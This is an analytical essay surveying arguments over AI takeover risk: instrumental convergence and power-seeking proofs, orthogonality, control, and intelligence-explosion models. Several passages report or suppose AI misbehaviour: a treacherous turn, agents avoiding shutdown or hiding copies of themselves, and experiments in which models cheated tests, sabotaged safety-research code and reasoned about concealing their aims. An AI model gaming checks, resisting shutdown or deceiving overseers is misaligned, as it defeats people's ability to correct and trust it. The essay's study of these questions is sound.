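None of this is very reassuring, even if it is right. A contest won by whoever builds the most powerful successors would hardly favour machines that set resources aside for people. Goertzel also says Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe that goals drift, which is odd, because both argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to *keep* its goals. If they are right, a machine with a bad goal will keep it, while Goertzel's view implies that a machine with a good goal may lose it. He says his approach offers no guarantees,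 and he calls natural selection, one of the main examples of an open-ended process, "extremely cruel and wasteful".

Today's leading systems fit neither picture neatly. Companies first train language models to predict human writing, which teaches the models a lot about what people value, much as Goertzel hoped. A modern chatbot can explain why paralysed faces are not what anyone means by smiling. But companies then train the same models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so Goertzel cannot dismiss the problems of reward as limited to a different kind of machine. A system may also understand what people want without pursuing it.

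Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the Singularity, has a more optimistic reason for rejecting the idea of a conflict between humans and machines. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he expects people to merge with their technology along the way, so that the superintelligences will be us. Goertzel likes this view, though he thinks the gap between the two dates will be shorter than 16 years. He also reports an objection from the researcher Hugo de Garis, that machinery could think so much faster and on such a scale that a merged being would have to hold back its machine part or become almost wholly machine. The human part might then do perhaps a quadrillionth of the thinking. Goertzel answers that humans did not make ants obsolete, but this offers little reassurance because people destroy ant nests when they build.

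Kurzweil's optimism depends heavily on timing, because people can become the superintelligence only if brain-computer interfaces improve as quickly as AI does. So far, AI has improved much faster.

### Who would be allowed to build it

Goertzel uses "Friendly AI vanguardism" for the belief that only a small, exceptionally rational group can be trusted to build superintelligence. He says this was more or less the Singularity Institute's informal plan in its early years, and he finds the same idea in Bostrom's book. Bostrom writes that an international project to build safe superintelligence would have to be an "extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise", whose scientists might have to live in physical isolation with a single vetted channel to the outside world. He adds that the project could in principle employ just one scientist.

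Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer on technology whom Goertzel consulted, was blunter: "This is the highway to tyranny." He predicted that those with guns and money would control the chosen few, and that AGI would then destroy most of mankind on behalf of the few. Goertzel wanted open development instead and led an open-source project, OpenCog. He admitted a terrorist group or a dictator could copy the code, but bet a worldwide community of developers would stay ahead of them.

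Bostrom's passage is less sinister when read in full. He was distinguishing the number of people who do the work from the number who decide its aims, and he suggested that all of humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations. Tsegaye was right to question whether the sponsors could control a sealed laboratory. But Goertzel's alternative has a similar problem. He has proposed an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would police dangerous technologies while more advanced AI emerged at a measured pace, and he concedes that it would be a kind of police state. He trusts it because it would also be compassionate, but somebody would have to make sure of that, and he accuses Bostrom of exaggerating that same problem.

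He wrote in 2015 that large companies were driving AI and that a secluded team under UN protection was very unlikely to emerge. He was right, and large companies still lead the field. But the charge of elitism no longer fits Yudkowsky, whose 2025 book with Soares makes no exception for an elite that shares their fears.

### Agar's two claims

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher better known for criticising radical human enhancement, joined the dispute in the journal that had published both Bostrom's 2002 paper and Goertzel's review. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, accuses Bostrom of running together two claims:

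- **A.** Progress in AI will probably produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of making humanity extinct, and people will then be able to do little to stop it.
- **B.** *If* a superintelligence forms that goal, people will be able to do little to stop it.

Only A gives a reason to delay research, but Agar says that Bostrom's scenarios support only B. In one scenario, people shut an AI in a box without any means of acting on the world, and it makes radio waves by shuffling the electrons in its circuits. Agar points out that if the AI must win every contest with people, a delay would be useless too, and the only safe course would be to abandon AI.

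He then argues that A is false, because people can rationally expect to solve the *control problem*, the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence acts in ways people can live with. For some unsolved problems, we have a good idea of where the answer will be found. When Agar wrote, the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could yet build one that would go 600, but battery designers only had to continue their existing work, and carmakers passed that mark within a few years. By contrast, catching a live *Tyrannosaurus* would require time travel, which no existing line of research leads to, so it would be foolish to start building a cage. Agar thinks the control problem is like the battery problem, and he says the solution will come from progress in AI.

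Agar argues that agency comes in degrees. Chess was easy for computers, but walking into a strange kitchen and making coffee was very hard, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Watson, the IBM system that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar calls such systems "clumsy" agents, and he expects bad goals to show up while the machines are still too clumsy to carry them out. If a cancer-research system adopted the goal of giving people cancer, its users would wonder why it had begun recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Engineers would notice the fault and correct it more easily than parents correct a child, because they could "rewrite any offending lines of code". Agar also expects the machines to keep one another in check as they mature.

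Agency did grow step by step, as he predicted, and agents that write software came into wide use before robots that make coffee in strangers' homes. But less than ten years after his article, companies were selling agents that browse the web, write and run programs, and work through long tasks with little supervision, which is quick for a process he called "very gradual". A system can also do damage through a computer network without having a physical body.

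The rest of Agar's case has aged worse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a modern model has no offending lines of code to rewrite. The comparison with batteries was doubtful from the start. Battery designers had a record of steadily improving range, which was what they wanted. AI researchers had a record of increasing capability, but Agar needed a separate record of increasing control. Unlike a battery, an AI might also behave better when it is being tested. Bostrom had already described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough not to. An AI with that strategy would not make the clumsy attempts that Agar expects people to catch. Goertzel's response to that scenario was more useful. He saw no reason to think it especially likely, but he suggested that researchers look for treacherous turns in experiments on weaker systems.

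Agar allows that a small risk of extinction would remain, and compares accepting it to going for a jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for most healthy people. But a jogger risks only his own life. Agar's main example of the benefits is a machine-learning system that would find patterns in cancer data and suggest treatments. By his own account, such a system would not need much agency, so people could have it without most of the risk he asks them to accept.

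### More, Wood and the price of waiting

Transhumanists have a particular reason to dislike delay: people die while they wait. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if the standard is only what is desirable for people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would die before it happened. He left open whether that was the right standard. Goertzel noted that he might well live to benefit from an AGI built in 2030, but probably not from one built in 2300.

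More's "Proactionary Principle" of 2005 takes into account what is lost by waiting. Under the *precautionary principle*, society should guard against a plausible harm until science gives good reason to relax. More's principle starts from the freedom to innovate, and anyone who proposes a restriction must count the opportunities it would destroy. For a transhumanist, these could include the lives that advanced AI would have saved.

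Transhumanists with the same values can disagree about whether to delay superintelligence because they estimate the risk of extinction differently, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million of the world's more than 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7%. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end all death at once. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would then be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, the extra year needs to remove only about a fourteenth of the danger. For someone who puts it at 0.5%, the delay could not be justified on these terms even if it removed all the danger. The calculation also overstates the case against delay, because no machine would stop every death on its first day.

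More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, objected in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More offered only two choices, to stop out of fear or to rush ahead for the benefits. Wood compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They could turn back or plunge in, but they could also look for a safer crossing and build a bridge. More replied in the comments that he had never proposed rushing ahead without safety measures, and that several measures in his essay would slow AI down compared with doing nothing.

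They also disagreed about how to calculate the risk. More had quoted a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight conditions that must all hold for AI to bring doom. The AI must have real intelligence, be an agent, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Multiplying eight probabilities usually gives a small number. If each condition has a 50% chance once the earlier ones are met, the result is 0.4%, though it is 17% at 80% each and 43% at 90%. Wood objected that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between systems, so their probabilities should be added.

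Multiplying probabilities works for the steps along one route to disaster, and adding them works for separate routes, though the sum is only approximate when more than one route could lead to disaster at once. Wood partly concedes this when he says that a catastrophe would come from a *combination* of two or more adverse developments. More conceded further, admitting that the multiplication had made him uneasy and agreeing that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but he held that a list of obstacles still suited the particular scenario of AI doom. Even for that scenario, the list includes unnecessary conditions, since the AI in Carlsmith's account need not be unique or self-improving.

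Wood and More still disagreed about regulation. More opposes rules that presume an innovation is harmful until it is proven safe, and he expects any central agency for AI to follow its own incentives and fall under the influence of the industry it regulates. He cites nuclear power in the United States as an example. He would rely on existing liability law, product recalls and insurance. Wood accepts trial and error where a failure would cause local "harm", because people can learn from it, but not where it could bring global "ruin". More's warning about agencies deserves an answer, and Wood offers little beyond a call to study where regulation has worked. But liability and insurance pay out only after the damage, and they require a court, a solvent company and a living claimant.

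## Would an advanced AI seek power over people?

Liability law would be poor protection against an AI that tried to take power, but this matters only if some AI would try. The usual reason to expect that is Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence, that survival, resources and similar means are useful for almost any final goal. Carlsmith's premises about alignment and power-seeking both rely on this claim. Philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to prove it, and others have found gaps in the proofs.

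### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the claim runs together three ideas:

- **Goal realization.** Power would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

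Only the claim that an AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree supports the fear of AI takeover, and that claim does not follow from power being useful for the AI's goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He pursues money more mildly, by drawing a salary. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

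An agent may also not pursue something useful because getting it has downsides. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some people reply that acquiring wealth and technology would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the machine's desires.

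The bank example depends on human scruples, though. Someone who didn't care about other people or fear prison might well rob the bank. The example doesn't show whether an AI would have anything that works like a scruple. People who expect a takeover have tried to show that it would not, or that it would seek power anyway. They have either tried to prove something about goals in general or looked at how training produces goals.

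### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known proof comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states with fixed moves between them. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing moves that collects as much reward as possible. They study what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

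"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from then on, averaged over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever collects an average of 1/2 per step. An agent that can settle in the better of two states collects an average of 2/3, so it has more power.

A small example shows why this affects behaviour. An agent can either shut down, which leaves it permanently in one end state, or enter a room and settle in one of two others, A and B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states, and an agent that cares about the long run will choose the end state with reward 3.

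| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

The agent enters the room in four cases out of six because the room has more places where the best reward could be, not because anyone gave it a goal of surviving.

The general proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown best. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives an assignment that makes the room best. Every case in favour of shutdown therefore has a partner in favour of the room, and the cases where B is best also favour the room. The same reasoning applies to larger environments, as long as the states on one side include a copy of those on the other.

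The tendency grows with the number of options. If the room had 99 end states, the best reward would be in the room in 99% of assignments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the guaranteed minimum for the original paper's small example from half of the assignments to three-quarters. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

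Turner and colleagues model optimal agents that see the whole state of their world, but they note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks hide part of the situation. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The original paper also includes a case in which gaining power is a detour, so moving towards it is best for only a third of reward functions. The paper explicitly presents its final step, from avoiding shutdown to hoarding resources at other agents' expense, as a conjecture.

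### Why the count does not predict behaviour

Thorstad has three objections to using this theorem as an argument for catastrophe, one of which he calls *premise shifting*. The theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown, but an agent that would rather keep running does not necessarily want to disempower humanity. In the usual argument, resistance to shutdown comes in later, to explain why people could not switch off a machine already trying to take over. The theorem's definition of power is also quite innocent, since an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

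The gap between avoiding shutdown and seeking power over people may be narrower than Thorstad suggests. An agent with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to interfere with whoever can shut it down. Even so, it could protect itself without ruling anyone, by hiding a copy of its program or by being so useful that nobody wants to turn it off.

His objection about *threat durability* is that engineers could easily remove the danger if the theorem were a good guide to it. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large cluster of harmless states. The agent can move between these states, doing something like counting sheep in each, but can never leave the cluster. If Dreamland has seven states and the room still has two, the best reward is in Dreamland in seven-ninths of reward assignments. By the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents would then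 choose Dreamland.

A defender could accept this, in which case engineers need only build a Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it means that the number of states does not determine what the agent does, which undermines the original count too. The defender could still insist that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that agents would care about. That is plausible, but the theorem was supposed to work without assumptions about what agents care about.

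*Motivational inertness* is the most damaging objection. The theorem compares an agent's actual values with rearranged versions, which may have no bearing on what the agent does. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who enjoys robbery, but it does not follow that Thorstad nearly became that man. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, training does not assign goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard.

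### Random desires and near-absolute power

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still finds little support for the usual fears. In a one-off choice between any two acts, the superintelligence is equally likely to prefer either. In larger and longer decisions, he finds three biases: it tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to favour acts that leave it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) are even more sceptical about one item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an instrumentally rational agent need not preserve its goals.

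Gallow describes two biases that conflict when an AI chooses whether to seek power. Gaining power early opens up more plans for later, so an AI with random desires is more likely to favour one of those plans. But such plans are also less predictable, which makes the AI less likely to favour them. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

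Gallow's results are less comforting than they might seem. He proves that if Sia's desires are random and she has three available acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one. If one of those acts would disempower humanity, that risk is too high to let her choose. With ten acts, the minimum falls to about 0.2%, but the actual chance could be higher. The reassurance in Gallow's account comes mostly from doubt about whether her desires would be random at all, and he sets that doubt aside.

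In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence claim against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Survival nearly always counts as an increase in power, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

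Most real choices involve gaining some abilities and losing others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of options by power can predict what agents will do in all such cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with three outcomes and hates the fourth should take the veto, because it guarantees a good result and the boost gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants just one outcome should take the boost, since 1/2 is better than 1/3. Predicting which option such an agent would choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

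The exception is a chance at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve nearly any goal, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world like today's, where many powerful parties hold each other in check, the convergence claim may predict relatively little.

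More power for one agent does not always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. But when people and machines have different goals and neither will defer, a gain in power for one side means the other loses at least some.

All these proofs assume that the agent is a single mind that consistently maximises something. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that language models do not work this way, since they generate answers partly by chance from plausible continuations of a conversation. This is a good reason not to apply the proofs directly to chatbots, but the objection is weaker for agents that companies train to finish long tasks, because that training rewards consistent pursuit of a result.

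### Would intelligence bring better motives?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that people project their own instincts onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that the human drive to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. In their view, an AI that never had to compete for social rank would have no reason to want to rule.

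This is a good answer to films about robots that hate people, but it doesn't address the argument from instrumental convergence, because the agent in the table above avoids shutdown without any drive to dominate. In an online debate the same year, LeCun made the stronger point that engineers choose a machine's objectives and can build safeguards into them. Whether that works depends on how reliably training produces the objectives they choose.

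Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligence can be neatly separated from values. She argues that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also have the common sense to understand what people want from it, so it would be unlikely to cause a disaster by taking an instruction too literally.

The behaviour of modern chatbots supports her point about understanding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best when he wrote. It refused, and replied that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

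But a system can understand people's values without sharing them, as a swindler understands his victims' hopes. GPT-4o's reply is evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan and that its training led it to reject one in conversation. It is weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do with a task to finish and the means to act.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop a concern like Mitchell's into the charge that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. The first requires *general* intelligence, like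 a person's but greater, while the second is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. A generally intelligent machine could presumably reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up a bizarre one. A purely instrumental machine might never reflect on its goals, but then it is hard to see how it would become dangerous. A chess program deals only with the board, so to threaten anyone it would first have to take account of things outside the game, such as electricity supplies, off-switches and people.

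Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. According to the standard argument, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it never considers that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

The best reply is that no such line is needed. The machine could consider every thought on their list, including that some goals are better than others, without being moved by any of them. Muehlhauser made much the same point to Goertzel about the Mickey Mouse machine. Müller and Cannon anticipate something like this and answer that anyone who relies on it must show that an agent can have moral insight without moral motivation. They add that the orthogonality thesis would then no longer be needed.

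Müller and Cannon may be right about the thesis, but the danger could remain even if the thesis is false. A takeover would require only one very capable system that did not care enough about people, even if most intelligent minds would come to care. Müller and Cannon do show that nobody can derive a forecast from "intelligence is compatible with any goal" without saying where the goals come from. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

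### What training has produced so far

Thorstad agrees that training can instil goals nobody intended. His examples resemble Carlsmith's boat race and maze. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. He argues that these were very simple systems with slightly wrong goals. An AI that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea is also misaligned, but nobody need fear it. He expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems learn from wider experience, and he says no known example comes close to the misalignment a takeover would require.

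Experiments on language models weaken that expectation. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, the model that had answered Thorstad sensibly, on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to a request for coding help. In each one, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. None of the examples concerned politics or the place of AI in the world. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

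In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become hostile, so the code itself was not the cause. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned something more general about what sort of assistant would quietly harm its user. In a 2026 version of the work in *Nature*, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

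Those results were only words, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that were open to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, and when asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses.

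Standard safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. This is a reason to be cautious about Thorstad's method of asking a chatbot what it would do. The team also found a simple way to reduce the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it still cheated.

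Neither study found a model with a stable, long-term plan to gain power. The settings were also artificial, although some AI agents took unauthorised actions outside the laboratory in 2026. The experiments undermine the hope that a good understanding of human values will keep errors in training small. These models went wrong in a recognisably human way, and their understanding of villains may have been part of the reason. The experiments also don't support the idea that an AI's goals would be random. The errors followed a pattern, and researchers could reduce them once they had noticed it.

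On present evidence, there is no good argument that most advanced AI systems would try to disempower humanity regardless of how they were trained. But training can give a capable system goals that its makers did not intend. If that system cares about long-run results, has no strong scruples and sees a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, it will have a reason to take that power. This weaker claim is close to Carlsmith's premise, which concerns only *some* misaligned systems, whereas Thorstad asks for proof about a wide range of agents.

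The chance that some advanced AI systems would seek power over people can be much higher than the chance that most would. If ten developers each trained a powerful system, and each system independently had a 5% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. Real systems are not independent, because developers use similar methods, so a common flaw might affect many of them at once. A developer who discovered the flaw could also warn the others. If only a few systems sought power, they would have to overcome people helped by all the other systems.

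## Could an AI system gain enough power to do it?

No AI system in use today could overpower humanity. The fear of a takeover depends on a forecast that later systems will be far more capable, and perhaps that they will arrive too suddenly for anyone to respond. People who expect such a leap usually do so because AI may take over the work of improving AI.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion"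 that left human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

A machine that can always improve itself may still not become much more intelligent. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a system in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. It could keep improving forever without exceeding double its original intelligence.

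Whether growth runs away depends on how strongly each gain helps to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the model that economists generally use:

rate of improvement = k × (present level)^r

Here k is a constant, and r measures how much a higher level speeds up further progress. If r is 2, doubling the level makes improvement four times as fast. The next doubling has twice as far to go, so it takes half as long. If r is ½, doubling the level makes improvement only about 1.4 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. The table compares these two cases with steady exponential growth, where r is 1. In all three, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

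| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 17 hours | 1 year | 23 years |
| All ten doublings | just under 2 years | 10 years | 75 years |

When r is above 1, the model reaches infinity at a definite date, two years from the start in the first column. Yudkowsky's early sum of ever-shorter doublings has the same form, and Ord traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

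Ord thinks that this model makes infinite growth look too easy, because it treats improvement as continuous. Researchers or machines must design, train and test each new system before it can help to build the next. Suppose that each round takes six months and adds the square of the present level. A system that starts at 1 would reach 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in two years, which is very fast but still finite. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero length, and Ord doubts that they could. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally flatten out at some limit set by chips, algorithms or training data.

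AI could be dangerous even if its abilities eventually stop improving. The limit could be far above human ability, and a thousandfold rise in two years would be enough to worry about.

### One system or a whole economy

Even a rapid intelligence explosion might not put one machine in charge. Starting in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that a single project, possibly a small one, could cross a threshold and then surge past the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As long as each neutron produced slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction died away. When the figure reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky also pointed to humans, whose brains are similar in design to those of chimpanzees but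 who have had a far greater effect on the planet.

Hanson accepted that growth might speed up enormously, but he expected the gains to spread across the economy. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. In the earlier jumps, no tribe or country kept the whole gain for itself, because others copied it or traded for it. Hanson thought that useful ability consists mostly of many small pieces of know-how, and he doubted that one team could produce them all.

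Yudkowsky later described the problem as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and treated it as an open research question. AI development since 2008 has given each side some support. Several leading companies have stayed close to one another in capability, and they depend on huge supplies of chips made by other firms, which looks more like Hanson's economy than a project in somebody's basement. But one general method, training large networks on vast amounts of data, has produced ability in many fields at once, which people would not have expected from Hanson's picture of slowly accumulated know-how.

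The faster AI capability grows, the larger the advantage a lead of a few months gives. If capability doubles once a year, a company that is three months ahead has a system about 19% more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the system eight times as capable. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

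### Diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good enough evidence that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim. He expects growth in intelligence to slow because researchers use up the easy ideas first, one slow component can hold up everything that depends on it, chips run into physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in performance.

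Economists have measured the first of these effects. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and others that research productivity is halving about every 13 years, so the amount of research must double in that time to keep progress steady. The standard example is chips, whose density doubled roughly every two years between 1971 and 2014. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had in 1971.

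The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If machines had done all the research, and the amount of work they could do had doubled whenever chip density did, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the problems, and progress would have kept accelerating. No machine could do that research at the time, and one that thought faster than people would still have had to wait years for a new chip factory. But the example shows that ideas can become much harder to find without preventing an explosion.

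Thorstad's evidence about performance is also open to question. He notes, for example, that exponential increases in computing power have raised the ratings of chess programs only linearly. Ord points out that the Elo scale used in chess is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo ratings could equally be described as exponential progress. Nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence in general.

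Bottlenecks seem to be the more serious obstacle. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this limit into a growth model. In the model, the long-run growth rate of research capacity is the lower of two rates: the rate at which effective computing power expands and the rate at which the remaining human-only work stops holding research back. An explosion happens only if research capacity grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

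*Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis against such criticism, but in a milder form than the one Thorstad attacks. It describes only "a period of rapid technological progress" once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Thorstad's objections are much weaker against this version, though the progress it describes could still be dangerous.

### The evidence in late 2026

Developers report that AI already does a good deal of their research work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their figures. At Anthropic, each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's staff estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model had made them about four times as productive. In one comparison, the same model made better research decisions than human researchers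 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

All these figures come from the companies themselves, and most measure activity rather than results. An eightfold increase in code, for example, does not imply an eightfold increase in progress. The overall pace of AI progress did not show a sustained doubling as these tools spread through the laboratories.

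Some sceptics have made stronger claims. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that every experiment in self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles, and that humans had devised every major advance since 2023. He also argued that returns were falling, because research spending had risen almost fivefold since 2020 while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit. The 2026 figures also make it harder to argue that AI contributes nothing to the research that produces it.

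Cunningham and colleagues examine whether this feedback is *self-sustaining*, meaning progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many tests. On past trends, gaining one point requires about 15% more *algorithmic efficiency*, the ability to get the same result from less computing power. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more research brings about 1% more efficiency. The feedback is therefore self-sustaining if a one-point gain in AI capability raises research productivity by at least 15%.

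The best available estimates fall short of 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, that is a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would make them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

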